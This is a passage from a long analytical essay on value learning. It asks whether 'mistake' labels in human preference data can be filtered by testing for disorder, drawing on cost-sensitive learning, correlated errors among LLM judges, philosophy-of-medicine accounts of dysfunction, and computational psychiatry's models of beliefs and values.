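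Weighting has a further weakness when many judges disapprove of the same thing. Suppose a weight of w turns the factor of 4 into 4<sup>w</sup>. A label with a weight of 0.3 then multiplies the odds by only about 1.5, but ten such labels multiply them by 64. The chatbot results show a similar weakness, with accuracy under weighting falling from 82.7% to 53.5% as biased comparisons rose from half of the data to five-sixths.

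### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 mistake labels, 700 mark ordinary errors, 100 mark disorders and 200 are disapproval labels. A disapproval label can be right by luck, but this example treats all 200 as false. The 20% share is only a convenient figure, because nobody has measured the real share of disapproval labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that between 1.4% and 48% of the labels in public preference datasets are unreliable, but that range includes errors of every kind.

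The test passes 5% of the ordinary errors, 80% of the disorders and 20% of the disapproval labels. The flag marks 10% of the ordinary errors, 50% of the disorders and 90% of the disapproval labels. The testers pass 70% of the disapproval labels they see in the rows where they share the judges' disapproval.

| Filter | Ordinary errors kept | Disorders kept | Disapproval labels kept | Total kept | Share that is disapproval |
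|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Keep only passes | 35 | 80 | 40 | 155 | 26% |
| Keep only passes; testers share the disapproval | 35 | 80 | 140 | 255 | 55% |
| Test flagged labels only | 634 | 90 | 56 | 780 | 7% |
| Test flagged labels only; testers share the disapproval | 634 | 90 | 146 | 870 | 17% |
| Discard every flagged label without a test | 630 | 50 | 20 | 700 | 3% |

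Keeping only the labels that pass the test makes the set worse by raising the share of disapproval labels, even though the test passes a disorder four times as readily as a disapproval label. This happens because 665 of the 700 ordinary errors fail, so only 115 of the 800 genuine labels pass, or 14%, compared with 20% of the disapproval labels. A better test would lower the share of disapproval labels, but even a perfect test, which passed every disorder and nothing else, would discard 700 of the 800 genuine labels.

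Testing only the flagged labels cuts the share of disapproval labels to 7% and keeps nine-tenths of the genuine labels. Most of the reduction comes from the flag, since discarding every flagged label without running a disorder test would cut the share to 3%. The test recovers about 44 genuine labels from the 300 flagged, but it also readmits 36 disapproval labels.

The rescued labels matter more than you would expect from their number, because 40 of them mark disorders in contested conduct, like the drinker's label or a label on an anorexic patient's refusal to eat. Without them, a learner would have little evidence in the cases where it could do a person serious harm by taking behaviour at face value. The test rescues almost no labels on ordinary errors in contested conduct. If a woman gives an unpopular church ten times what she intended because she misread the form, the flag catches her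 label and the test rejects it because she has no disorder.

This assumes the flag works. If it marked only half of the disapproval labels, the share after testing would be 14%, no matter how fair the testers were.

### What the threshold should be

Whether 44 genuine labels are worth 36 false ones depends on what each kind of error costs. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general principle of choosing whatever has the lowest expected cost. Let g be the probability that a label is genuine. Keeping the label risks a cost C<sub>keep</sub> if it is false, and discarding it risks a cost C<sub>discard</sub> if it is true. Keeping is the better bet when (1 − g) × C<sub>keep</sub> is smaller than g × C<sub>discard</sub>, which rearranges to

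g > C<sub>keep</sub> / (C<sub>keep</sub> + C<sub>discard</sub>).

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the same threshold for classifiers in general, and adds that each record can have its own threshold when misclassification costs differ between records.

The formula uses g, but a disorder test estimates q. For the traveller's label, q is near zero and g is near one, and this gap ruins the design that keeps only passes. Among the flagged labels, q is slightly more useful: 40% of them are genuine, compared with 55% of those that pass the test. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and the designer should keep the labels that pass. If keeping a false label is four times as bad as discarding a true one, the threshold is 80% and the designer should discard every flagged label without testing. The test would be worth running at that threshold only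 if it let through no more than about 6% of the flagged disapproval labels, instead of 20%.

Some evidence suggests that a filter does more damage by keeping bad labels than by discarding good ones. In *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, Brodley and Friedl (2011) deliberately corrupted labels in five datasets, including satellite images and credit applications, and used three learning algorithms as a filter. A cautious version discarded a label only if all three algorithms disagreed with it, and a stricter version discarded it if at least two did. With the heaviest corruption of the satellite data, the cautious filter kept 66% of the bad labels and discarded 10% of the good ones, while the strict filter kept 37% and discarded 29%. The strict filter generally led to more accurate classifiers. Brodley and Friedl think its advantage is greatest when data are plentiful, because other good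 labels can then make up for the lost ones.

They also warn that a filter may mistake a genuine exception for an error, which limits how far their result applies here. A disorder filter would discard the church donor's label and others like it, rather than good labels at random, and data about missed trains cannot replace them. The harm to the person also varies. If the learner keeps a false label on a slave's escape, it will treat his freedom as something he does not want. If it discards a true label on the drinker, it may go on buying him beer. A designer who sets one threshold for both cases assumes that these errors are equally bad.

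### When the testers share the disapproval

If the testers disapprove of the same conduct as the judges, the share of disapproval goes back up from 7% to 17%, close to where it was with no filter. Such testers pass 70% of the flagged disapproval labels but only 36% of the flagged genuine ones, so a label that passes is less likely to be genuine (26%) than one that fails (59%). The designer would do better to reverse every verdict, but she doesn't know this.

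The usual remedy for unreliable testers is to use more of them. Suppose three fair testers each pass 20% of disapproval labels and 80% of disorders. If their errors are independent, a majority vote passes 10% and 90%. If all three make their errors on the same labels, the vote does no better than a single tester. And if each tester passes 70% of disapproval labels, a majority vote with independent errors passes 78%, which is worse than a single tester.

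Language models do tend to err together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, made ten judges out of five models by giving each model two different prompts. The judges decided which of two answers was better, and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n<sub>eff</sub> = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

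With ρ at 0.21, the ten judges provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. The formula also implies a ceiling of 1/ρ, so at that correlation even a thousand judges would count for fewer than five. More accurate models also shared errors. Three leading models from different companies were each right more than nine times in ten, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for another panel, in which the best single judge was more accurate than the majority vote. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models share more of their errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. But Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between models from one company and models from several, so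 a designer can't rely on using several suppliers to fix the problem.

These experiments show that agreement among models is weaker evidence than it looks. None of them had models judge disorders, and they don't show whether the models all disapprove of any particular conduct.

More labels would not help either. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models a person's comparison of two options as

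ℓ = η + βΔ,

where ℓ is the log-odds of choosing one option over the other, Δ is how much better it really is by the person's considered standards, β is how much attention she pays to the difference, and η is whatever pushes her towards an option regardless of its merits. Xing has in mind things like the order or format of the options, but disapproval fits the same slot. A learner that sees only the choices can estimate ℓ as precisely as it likes and still not know how much of it is η. Suppose ℓ is 2 and the judge is paying full attention, so that β is 1. The drinker's evening may then be a serious mistake that the judge has assessed fairly, with η at 0 and Δ at 2, or no mistake at all in the eyes of a judge who hates drink, with η at 2 and Δ at 0. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make a related argument about raters who work under strain.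 Random errors average out as labels accumulate, but a lean in one direction does not, even if the raters never influence each other. They offer this as a hypothesis to test and have not measured the effect.

Hossain and colleagues recommend choosing the voting method with a small set of examples whose answers the designer trusts. A disorder filter would need such a set too, and whoever supplied the answers would have to be free of the disapproval that the filter is supposed to catch. Brodley and Friedl point out that when one process has labelled all the data, the examples held back for checking contain the same systematic errors as the rest. If Cartwright's colleagues had supplied the trusted answers, a filter that kept his diagnosis of runaway slaves would have been scored as correct.

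## Can dysfunction be read off biology?

A disorder filter needs trusted answers that do not come from the judges or their colleagues. Biology could supply them if dysfunction is a matter of fact, as Wakefield and Boorse hold, because a tester could then establish it without relying on anyone's disapproval. But Wakefield and Boorse disagree about what a function is, and each definition requires a choice that no measurement can settle. Even if biologists settled every such question, a value learner would still need a reason to treat a dysfunction as a mistake.

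### Two definitions of function

Philosophers call Wakefield's evolutionary definition the selected-effects account, because it identifies a mechanism's function with the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Hearts pump blood and make a noise, but their function is pumping, because animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants and the noise made no difference. To apply this definition, a program would need information about what a mechanism did in earlier generations, what the rival variants did, and which difference between them mattered. Anatomy and comparison with other animals supply most of this information for the heart, but much of the evidence about whatever makes a man want another drink was lost when his ancestors died.

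Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, relies on the present instead. His biostatistical theory defines a function as the typical contribution that a part or process makes to survival and reproduction within a reference class, the group with which we compare a person. The class is "an age group of a sex of a species", such as girls aged seven to nine. The contribution must be typical because a lucky accident doesn't create a function: a squirrel that gets its tail stuck in a crack may escape a passing car, but squirrels' tails are not for avoiding cars. A healthy part is ready to perform all its functions with at least typical efficiency, and a disease is an internal state that pushes some ability below that level. In symbols, a part has a dysfunction when

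e < μ<sub>C</sub> − d,

where e is how efficiently the part performs its function, μ<sub>C</sub> is the average efficiency in the reference class C, and d is how far below average a part must fall before it counts as pathological. Boorse leaves d open. He requires only "a certain distance below the population mean", in a phrase that *Learning from disability studies to introduce the role of the individual* quotes.

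| What a program would need | Selected effects | Biostatistical theory |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism's function | The effect that made earlier versions of it spread | Its typical contribution to survival and reproduction |
| Evidence for that function | Past environments and rival variants | Measurements of living people |
| A choice that someone must make | How to describe the effect | Which people to compare |
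| A standard for failure | A line between producing the effect and failing to | The distance d |

Boorse admits that biologists' interests partly decide which goals matter. An ecologist might ask what a trait does for an ecosystem, and a geneticist what it does for the genes. He chooses survival and reproduction because physiology textbooks do, and argues that once the goals are fixed, whether a part contributes to them is a matter of fact.

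Wakefield thinks the two definitions agree about most actual cases. Boorse (2024), in *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory*, adds that if Wakefield dropped his harm requirement, the two definitions would differ only in their views of function. This difference still matters for a filter, because the definitions leave different things undecided, and disapproval can influence how those things are decided.

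### One selection history, several functions

*Functional Indeterminacy, Addiction, and the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis* (*Philosophy of Science*, 2025) argues that a trait's selection history can support more than one accurate description of its function. It borrows an example from Karen Neander, a philosopher who defended the selected-effects account. A change in an antelope's haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, made the animal take up more oxygen. This let it live at higher altitudes, where it left more descendants. Given this history, the trait's function can be accurately described as taking up oxygen, as making life at altitude possible, or as increasing the number of descendants.

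As long as a mechanism's effects occur together, nobody needs to choose which one is its function, but in the drinker's case they separate. Suppose his brain contains a mechanism that makes him repeat whatever has felt rewarding. For his ancestors, these were mostly food, safety and sex, so the mechanism also made them repeat what helped them survive and reproduce. In the drinker, the mechanism works perfectly if its function is to reinforce whatever feels rewarding, but fails every evening if its function is to reinforce what helps him survive and reproduce. His ancestors' history gives no reason to prefer either description, because for them the two effects usually occurred together.

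According to the paper, people's values then influence which description they choose. Someone who thinks heavy drinking is a bad way to live will tend to prefer the description in which something has broken. The paper looks for this influence in theories of how addiction develops, decisions about where addiction begins, and claims that modern drugs exploit ancient mechanisms.

Those who call addiction a brain disease point to changes in regions that handle reward, emotion, memory and self-control. Marc Lewis, who considers addiction a well-learned habit rather than a disease, replies that the same regions change whenever someone repeatedly pursues a very attractive goal. Pursuing money or a lover also involves these changes, and natural selection plausibly favoured both pursuits. A brain scan alone therefore can't identify a dysfunction, but addiction could still involve one. Tumours, for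 example, grow by cell division as healthy tissue does, yet they are unhealthy.

Compulsion might provide a sharp threshold between addiction and milder habits if people with an addiction could not stop, but some stay abstinent when researchers offer them prizes for it. No one has also found a brain change that alcohol, drug and behavioural addictions share and milder habits lack. The paper infers too quickly that values must therefore help to draw the line. A committee can pick an arbitrary cut-off for high blood pressure without approving or disapproving of anyone. Boorse calls the precise line "usually academic" because most patients are well to one side of it. The line would matter more in a filter, because moving it changes how many drinkers' labels the AI system treats as correct.

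The most troubling argument against the drinker's label is evolutionary mismatch, which arises when the environment changes faster than the genes. Type 2 diabetes, for example, may result from a sedentary life in a body that evolved for a more active one. Randolph Nesse and Kent Berridge suggested in 1997 that drugs similarly "hijack" the brain's mechanisms for pleasure and desire, which evolved without exposure to drugs in such quantities. Wakefield requires an internal mechanism to fail. Yet a drug can hijack a mechanism only if that mechanism still responds to reward, so perhaps nothing inside the drinker has failed and the trouble lies in the supply of cheap alcohol. Drinking may eventually ruin his liver, which would certainly be a dysfunction, but his addiction would then be only a risk factor for it.

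One could equally say that a mechanism that drives a man towards ruin no longer performs its function. The paper suggests that social norms may influence which interpretation an observer prefers, since many people condemn methamphetamine and hardly anyone condemns caffeine. Unlike the problem of thresholds, this ambiguity affects even the most severe cases, and a complete account of the drinker's brain might not resolve it.

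Wakefield accepts that evolutionary explanations may be indeterminate, but he thinks this is a problem for all of evolutionary biology, and that medicine can adopt whatever solution biologists find. The paper agrees with him that psychiatry is no worse off here than the rest of medicine, and it doesn't conclude that mental disorders are unreal. His reply is a good defence of psychiatry, but it is less helpful to a tester who must estimate q, the probability that Tuesday's drink came from a harmful dysfunction. Biologists can explain why the antelope's haemoglobin spread without choosing among the three descriptions, so they may never produce a solution for medicine to adopt. The tester could set q at one half, but more evidence about the drinker would not change that number, because the uncertainty is about how to describe him.

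### Whom to compare a person with

Boorse's theory doesn't depend on lost evolutionary history, but it does need a reference class to compare a person with, such as people of the same age and sex. Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, argues that choosing the class already decides who counts as healthy.

Her simplest example is a separate class for heavy drinkers. Suppose that on some hypothetical measure of liver function, men of 50 average 100 points, heavy drinkers of the same age average 70, and d is 20. If a heavy drinker scores 65, the same liver is dysfunctional compared with other men's, because 65 is below 80, but normal compared with other heavy drinkers', because 65 is above 50. Boorse obviously wants to exclude such a class, but he can't do so by saying that heavy drinkers have diseased livers, since the theory is supposed to be how we determine which livers are diseased.

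Boorse says that a reference class must be "a natural class of organisms of uniform functional design". Kingma finds no reading of these words that allows classes based on age and sex but excludes classes based on disease. Diseases occur in nature too. Requiring a class to be common would exclude queen bees and admit short-sighted people. Requiring uniformity doesn't help either, because people with a genetic syndrome can be as uniform as people of one sex. If "design" means whatever is in the genes, it includes Huntington's disease. If it means whatever natural selection maintains, sickle-cell anaemia is a problem, because selection maintains it and it is still a disease.

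Kingma then imagines a rival theory, the XST, which is identical to Boorse's except that it also groups people by sexual orientation. Boorse's theory classifies a gay man's sexual attraction as a disease because it contributes less to reproduction than is typical among all men of his age. The XST compares him only with other gay men, so it does not classify his attraction as a disease. The theories do not differ on any fact about him, so choosing between them requires deciding whether sexual orientation is a proper basis for comparison. Kingma thinks this decision may reflect our ideas about normal attraction.

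Kingma expects Boorse to reply that his classes are the ones that the concept of disease involves. Choosing wood over concrete for a house is a value judgement, but it does not make "wood" an evaluative word. *Osteoporosis and risk of fracture* (Binney, 2022) reports that Boorse actually replies that he is analysing a concept doctors already use. He says rival concepts like the XST "exist only in the minds of philosophers", and doctors do not choose among them.

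Binney shows that practical aims sometimes decide which people a patient is compared with. Osteoporosis is a loss of bone density that makes fractures more likely. Under a definition from a World Health Organization meeting, a person has it when their bone density is at least 2.5 standard deviations below the average for young adults. Older women usually have thinner bones than younger women, so under Boorse's theory they should be compared with women of their own age. Doctors instead compare both older women and older men with young women, because they want to predict fractures and think people with the same risk should get the same diagnosis. Boorse had noticed the problem with older women. He suggested that old age may not be a proper stage of human life, in which case young adults would be the right comparison, but he saw that this would make the menopause a disease.

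*Reference-Class Problems Are Real* (2024) makes the same case with children, for whom doctors adjust the comparison using what they already know about health and disease. Defenders of Boorse have looked for a factual rule to fix the classes. Wiśniewski (2012), in *On Elselijn Kingma's What Is It to Be Healthy?*, proposed excluding any class whose shared feature reduces its members' chances of survival. Kingma replied in *A note on being healthy* that people with glucose in their urine would then be a legitimate class, because diabetes, rather than the glucose, shortens their lives. *Health and Reference Classes* (2020) argues that Kingma demands too much of a theory, and that one can choose between rival theories of health without relying on values.

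Kingma shows that Boorse has not justified his reference classes, though someone still might. Even then, his theory would be of little use to a filter. Boorse accepts his theory's result for homosexuality, and insists only that a disease need not be bad or need treatment. A filter that used his theory alone would therefore pass a label that a hostile doctor wrote in 1950. If the designer added sexual orientation as a reference class to prevent this, the filter would give the answer she had already chosen.

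### By-products and defences

Both definitions assume that failure matters only in mechanisms that help people survive and reproduce. *Mental Disorder as a Roschian Concept* (Lilienfeld and Marino, 1995) points out that this leaves out abilities such as arithmetic. Humans did not evolve to do arithmetic, which is probably a by-product of abilities that natural selection did favour, yet doctors regard its loss, acalculia, as a disorder. But widening the definitions to cover by-products might wrongly count an atheist persecuted by his neighbours as having a harmful dysfunction, since religious belief may be a by-product too.

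Wakefield answered in 1999 that the harm and the failed function need not be the same thing. A person who can't learn arithmetic despite good teaching probably has some underlying brain mechanism that isn't doing what it evolved to do, and the harm is the resulting trouble with sums. By the same reasoning, the atheist has no disorder unless someone can find a failed mechanism behind his disbelief. Lilienfeld and Marino (1999), in *Essentialism Revisited*, objected that this would give a man who loses the use of his arms "cooking disorder" and "bathing disorder". Their objection is to the names, and Wakefield can reply that the man has one disorder with many harmful effects. The names don't matter for filtering mistake labels, which depends on whether a failed mechanism led to a particular choice.

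Lilienfeld and Marino's objection about variation is harder to answer. Natural selection often favours middling levels of a trait, with the advantage shrinking gradually towards both extremes. Anxiety is probably like this. Wakefield says that a vague boundary is harmless as long as there are clear cases on either side, but Lilienfeld and Marino reply that a smooth curve has no boundary at all, not even a vague one. They compare disorder to the concept of a lake. Lakes are real, but geology doesn't determine where ponds end and lakes begin. They call disorder a "Roschian" concept, after the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, meaning that people apply it by comparing a case with a typical example. If they are right, a tester can still recognise severe anxiety, but she should not expect biology to supply the cut-off.

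Lilienfeld and Marino also argue that some disorders are defences that work as they evolved to. Vomiting after food poisoning expels the poison. When people faint at the sight of blood, their heart rate and blood pressure drop, which would have reduced bleeding before anyone had bandages. In panic disorder, many patients believe that a racing heart means a heart attack, so their fight-or-flight system responds as it would to mortal danger. Wakefield counts panic as a dysfunction when it occurs outside the situations for which the response evolved. Lilienfeld and Marino answer that the response fits the danger as the patient perceives it.

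A man runs out of a supermarket in a panic, but he is not having a heart attack. He wanted to finish his shopping and was in no danger, and he would say so himself an hour later. These are the important facts for a value learner, and calling his exit a mistake seems right whether or not his panic system was dysfunctional.

### When a dysfunction is evidence of a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann raise an objection that philosophers of medicine had no reason to consider. A designer can't separate mistakes from values by explaining human biases as behaviour that was optimal in the environment where our ancestors evolved, because this assumes that people want whatever natural selection favours, and they don't. Let F be a reward function that scores a person's life by the number of descendants. A couple who use contraception because they want no children have a huge value shortfall by F and perhaps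 none by R, their actual values. Replacing R with F would be a normative assumption that almost nobody would accept.

Neither definition of dysfunction goes that far, because both concern the parts of a person, and the couple's parts may all be working. But the gap between F and R also appears in individual parts. Boorse himself remarks that sterility might have been a blessing to the parents of a large family before contraception, and that short sight is useful to a man who wants to stay out of the infantry. Mechanisms that work can also act against the person who has them. Hunger evolved when food was often scarce, and it leads many people who now have plenty of food to eat more than they want to.

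Dysfunction can still be evidence of a mistake without being the same thing. Suppose that, for some kind of choice, a dysfunction lies behind 30% of mistakes and 10% of sensible decisions. These figures are hypothetical. If a judge's label is as likely to be true as false, and a tester then finds a dysfunction, Bayes' rule gives

odds that the choice was a mistake = 1 × 0.3/0.1 = 3,

which is a probability of 75%. If she finds none, the odds are 0.7/0.9, and the probability falls only to about 44%. So a designer who uses biology this way should let a dysfunction raise her confidence in a label but should not discard the label for lack of one. That would protect the labels on missed trains and panicked exits. The catch is that the 30% and the 10%, like any figure for the judges' accuracy, would rest on a normative assumption.

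The figures would also differ greatly between mechanisms. Suppose a woman whose memory is failing pays the same bill twice. Memory evolved because it helped her ancestors survive and reproduce, but it helps with almost any goal, including hers, so its failure is good evidence that the second payment was a mistake. Sexual attraction, by contrast, helps determine what a person's goals are. Even if Boorse is right that homosexuality involves a dysfunction, a gay man who chooses a male partner is still choosing the partner he wants, and the dysfunction gives no reason to think he chose wrongly. A filter that treated the two dysfunctions alike would wrongly count his choice as a mistake.

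In the notation of the impossibility theorem, a failure in the planner p is evidence of a mistake, while a failure in whatever produced the reward function R is not. Biology does not divide the brain's mechanisms into parts of p and parts of R, and telling the two apart was the learner's original problem. This is one reason addiction is hard to classify. Years of drinking may have changed what the drinker wants, so that his evening drink gets him what he values. Or they may have left his values alone and weakened his ability to act on them, so that the drink is a mistake. Natural selection favoured wanting and acting together, because neither leaves descendants without the other, so evolutionary history does not show which of them has gone wrong in him.

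## Can dysfunction be defined as a failure of computation?

Computational psychiatry describes mental illness with mathematical models of how people learn and decide. These models have separate terms for what a person wants and how they pursue it, a distinction that evolutionary history leaves unclear in the drinker's case. In *The computational psychiatry of reward*, Moutoussis, Story and Dolan (2015) assume that healthy people make the best decisions they can with the resources they have. On this view, a person has a mental disorder if their decision-making machinery works badly, not if it merely receives bad information.

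This definition requires no evidence about anyone's ancestors. It also avoids Boorse's problem of choosing whom to compare a person with, because researchers can set a task whose best solution can be calculated and compare the person's choices with that solution. But outside the laboratory, the best solution usually depends on what the person wants.

### The parts of a decision

Huys, Guitart-Masip and colleagues (2015), in *Decision-Theoretic Psychiatry*, sort failures of decision-making into three classes. A person may misunderstand the task, use faulty mechanisms to solve it, or have learned from misleading experience. Schulz and Dayan (2020), in *Computational Psychiatry for Computers*, call these the wrong problem, the wrong solution and the wrong environment. An anxious person who tries to avoid every possible catastrophe may do so very well but is solving the wrong problem. Someone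 who relies on habit may keep repeating an action long after it has stopped being useful, which is a wrong solution.

The wrong environment is the hardest class for a filter to handle, because nothing in the person need be broken. Children who have found adults unreliable wait less long for a promised treat, which is sensible if the treat may never come. If such a child moves to a reliable home and still never waits, she may not discover that waiting now gets her the treat. Her choice is a mistake, though her learning worked as it should. Moutoussis and colleagues accept that their approach draws no firm line between a diseased decision-maker and a badly adapted one. Their definition of a "damaged" brain is broad enough to include that of anyone who, after an ordinary childhood, needs to speak a new language without an accent.

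They also list five things that a good decision needs, each of which can fail separately.

| What the person needs | An example of failure |
|---|---|
| Categories that can describe the situation | She can think of herself only as worthy or worthless |
| An accurate idea of what causes the things she observes | She does not know that palpitations have harmless causes, so a racing heart means serious illness to her |
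| The ability to reason from an observation back to its cause | A cognitive impairment prevents her from doing so |
| An accurate idea of what her actions will lead to | She believes that nothing she does will reliably turn out well |
| Suitable values for the possible outcomes | Relief from the next drink counts for too much and the misery afterwards for too little |

The first four concern how well she understands the world and her place in it, and other people can check at least some of that. The fifth requires a standard for how much tomorrow should count, because without one a tester can't say that the drinker gives too little weight to tomorrow's misery. According to Moutoussis and colleagues, no rigorous standard exists, so the statistical link between addiction and discounting the future doesn't by itself show that people with addictions discount it wrongly.

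### A false belief or a strong aversion?

Suppose that two women stay at home every evening because they are afraid of an attack. The first puts the chance of an attack at 0.5 and its cost to her at 10. The second puts the chance at 0.05 and the cost at 100. Going out costs them nothing if no attack happens, and an evening at home costs each of them 3 in boredom and missed company. Their expected losses from going out are

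0.5 × 10 = 5 and 0.05 × 100 = 5.

Both women stay in, since 5 is more than 3. Both would go out if staying at home had a disutility of 6, or if a companion halved the risk. Only the product of probability and disutility affects these choices, so observing them can't distinguish a false belief from a strong aversion.

If the true chance is 0.05, the first woman's expected loss from going out is 0.5, and she is making a mistake by her own values, while the second woman is not. The difference matters a great deal to a value learner, because a judge who thinks both women are timid might give them the same mistake label, which would be false for the second.

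Decision theorists have a general result about this ambiguity. In their models, a person who chooses well takes the action a that minimises the expected loss

Σ<sub>s</sub> P(s) × L(s, a),

where s runs over the ways the world might be, P(s) is how likely the person thinks each one is, and L(s, a) is how bad the action would be in that case. A decision rule specifies what someone does in response to each thing they might observe. It is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. Always buying the dearer of two identical tickets is inadmissible, for example, because buying the cheaper one saves money whatever happens.

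By the complete class theorem, every admissible decision rule is optimal for some pair of prior beliefs (those a person holds before seeing the evidence) and cost function. To see why, suppose a street is either safe or dangerous, and plot each rule as a point whose coordinates are its expected losses in the two cases. The admissible rules lie along the lower left edge of the plot. If people may also pick between rules at random, this edge has no dents, so a straight line can touch it at any admissible rule without any other rule falling below the line. The line's slope gives the odds of danger at which that rule is best. Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues (2010), in *Observing the Observer (I)*, add that the pair of beliefs and costs is never unique.

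Restricting the rules to admissible ones gives little protection, because anyone who is free to choose the cost function can make any behaviour optimal. The greedy pair in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does this. Assuming that people reason well doesn't solve the problem either, even though it limits the planner, which the theorem lets vary freely. The two women both reason perfectly, and an observer still can't tell what either of them values, because a planner includes a person's beliefs as well as her reasoning.

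A tester who defines dysfunction as a failure to choose optimally will therefore find none unless she first decides what people should want. Moutoussis and colleagues say researchers usually decide this by assuming that two lumps of sugar are better than one for a hungry person, measuring how hard their subjects work for sugar, and counting a large departure from the best trade-off as a disorder of motivation. That is reasonable for sugar, although even there Moutoussis and colleagues ask what happens if the hungry person is overweight. They warn that in harder cases researchers may adopt convenient social norms and end up with a standard that is only "pseudo-normative". Disapproval could enter a computational test in this way, and the equations would make it harder to see.

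### Addiction as sound inference

*Optimal inference with suboptimal models* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2015) applies the theorem to addiction. In its "limited offer" game, a player holds a small offer of 9 to 35 pence and decides on each turn whether to accept it or wait for one of 80 pence. A game lasts four or eight turns. The longer the player waits, the more likely the small offer is to vanish and the less likely the large one is to appear.

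Schwartenbeck and colleagues' model of a player includes an estimate of how quickly the small offer will vanish and a level of confidence that a plan will succeed, which they call precision. They fitted the model to real players and found that those with higher precision waited longer. They then simulated 256 games for each of several combinations of beliefs. Simulated players with low precision behaved erratically and tended to accept the small offer too early, as an impulsive person might. Those who underestimated the risk of losing the offer waited too long, like a gambler who feels sure of winning. The researchers suggest that people with addictions combine low precision with an underestimate of risk.

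In every simulation, the player drew sound conclusions from its prior beliefs, so its addictive choices came from unusual priors. In the paper's words, people who make such choices behave less optimally "than our prior beliefs suggest they should behave", where "our" refers to the observers.

The simulations generated hypotheses for later experiments with patients. They do not show that addiction works that way, because the theorem had already guaranteed that some set of beliefs would make the choices look sound. More usefully, they show that different beliefs can produce similar behaviour. A player who overestimates the risk of losing the offer also accepts early, which Schwartenbeck and colleagues connect with the anxiety in obsessive-compulsive disorder.

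Some of these beliefs are plainly true or false. The experimenters set the odds of the offer vanishing, so they know when a player has the odds wrong. Precision is harder to judge. If the drinker has broken his resolution on most evenings this year, he may be right to doubt that he will keep it tonight, yet that doubt may still be part of why he drinks.

Perhaps a tester could call a belief pathological whenever it fits the world badly. Parr, Rees and Friston take roughly this view in *Computational Neuropsychology and Bayesian Inference* (2018). They describe a patient as making optimal inferences from suboptimal priors, and argue that a brain whose priors differ greatly from the world will fail to control what happens to it. This view works well for Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which people with eye disease see things that are not there. On their account, the brain keeps guessing what is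 in view, but the damaged eyes no longer send the signals that would correct a wrong guess.

But Parr and colleagues include a person's culture in the world that the brain has to fit. In Louisiana in 1851, a slave who expected to live as a free man fitted that world very badly, as did a gay man in most places in 1950. A filter using this criterion would therefore need to restrict it to beliefs about matters of fact, such as whether a figure is really in the doorway.

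That restriction is hard to apply in active inference, the theory that Parr and Schwartenbeck both use, because it represents goals as beliefs too. *What is value* (Friston, Adams and Montague, 2012) shows how to express a cost function as beliefs about the states a person will end up in. *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)* (Moutoussis, Fearon and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of someone in a pub who would choose hot chocolate three times out of four and Guinness otherwise. Its model represents this preference as a prior belief, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. If the pub has run out of chocolate, he is unlucky rather than mistaken about what he wants. To check only factual beliefs, a tester would have to identify the beliefs that are really goals, and that again requires separating the planner from the reward function.

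### Telling the explanations apart

The obvious way to distinguish the two women is to ask them. The first will say that an attack is as likely as not, and the second that attacks are rare but she could not bear one. Moutoussis, Story and Dolan recommend using what people say alongside what they do. To show why, they describe two buttons, one that delivers a piece of jellied eel on four presses out of ten and another that delivers one on six. Someone who likes both buttons equally may be bad at judging frequencies, or may be good at it and not care about eel. A tester who asks will probably find out which, if she believes the answer. But people can misreport their own reasons, so believing them is a normative assumption.

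Well-chosen bets could also help. Suppose a ticket pays £100 if someone attacks a stranger who walks down the same street tonight. The first woman should pay up to £50 for it and the second only up to £5. This separates them if both want the money, do not mind how they get it, and think the stranger's risk is the same as their own. More generally, Daunizeau and colleagues point out that a researcher who adds assumptions about the likely beliefs and costs can often find a single best estimate of both. Assumptions about what a person values are normative assumptions, though the ones about the ticket seem harmless enough.

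A tester can also compare a person's choices across many tasks, since a belief or an aversion that belongs to the person should appear in more than one. *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour* (2025) offers some support. It compared two models of how participants behaved in a task about gains and a task about losses. One model gave each participant the same prior in both tasks, and the other allowed a different prior in each. The single-prior model better described an estimated 58% of participants in one block of trials and 69% in another.

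All these methods assume that people represent beliefs and costs separately. Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, tested this by switching people between combinations of probabilities and costs that call for the same best response, just as 0.5 × 10 and 0.05 × 100 give the same product. Someone who keeps track of both must learn new values after a switch and may make errors for a while, whereas someone who has learned a response by trial and error can keep responding as before. The results supported separate beliefs and costs in a task about timing an interval, but not in one about adjusting to a rotated view of one's own movements. If the drinker reaches for the bottle out of a habit learned by trial and error, there may be no fact about whether he overvalues the drink or misjudges how he will feel the next morning.

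The most convincing evidence of dysfunction comes from knowing the mechanism. Moutoussis, Fearon and colleagues concede that any behaviour is optimal under some set of priors and utilities, but they think that some behaviour results from broken inference, and name drug-induced psychosis and dementia as likely cases. A man who takes a drug might become certain for six hours that his neighbours are spying on him. Someone could write down priors that justify his certainty, but only the drug explains why those priors would appear as it took effect and vanish as it wore off. In dementia, doctors can often see the loss of brain tissue, and patients also fail at things that nobody disapproves of, such as finding the way home.

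I would accept both conditions as dysfunctions on this evidence, but a computational model adds little, since doctors recognised them without one. A filter most needs help with addiction and anxiety, whose mechanisms are much less clear.

### How well researchers can measure the parameters

To use any of this on mistake labels, a tester would need measurements of individual people. Researchers get these by fitting a model to a person's choices to estimate parameters such as how fast the person learns or how much effort deters them.

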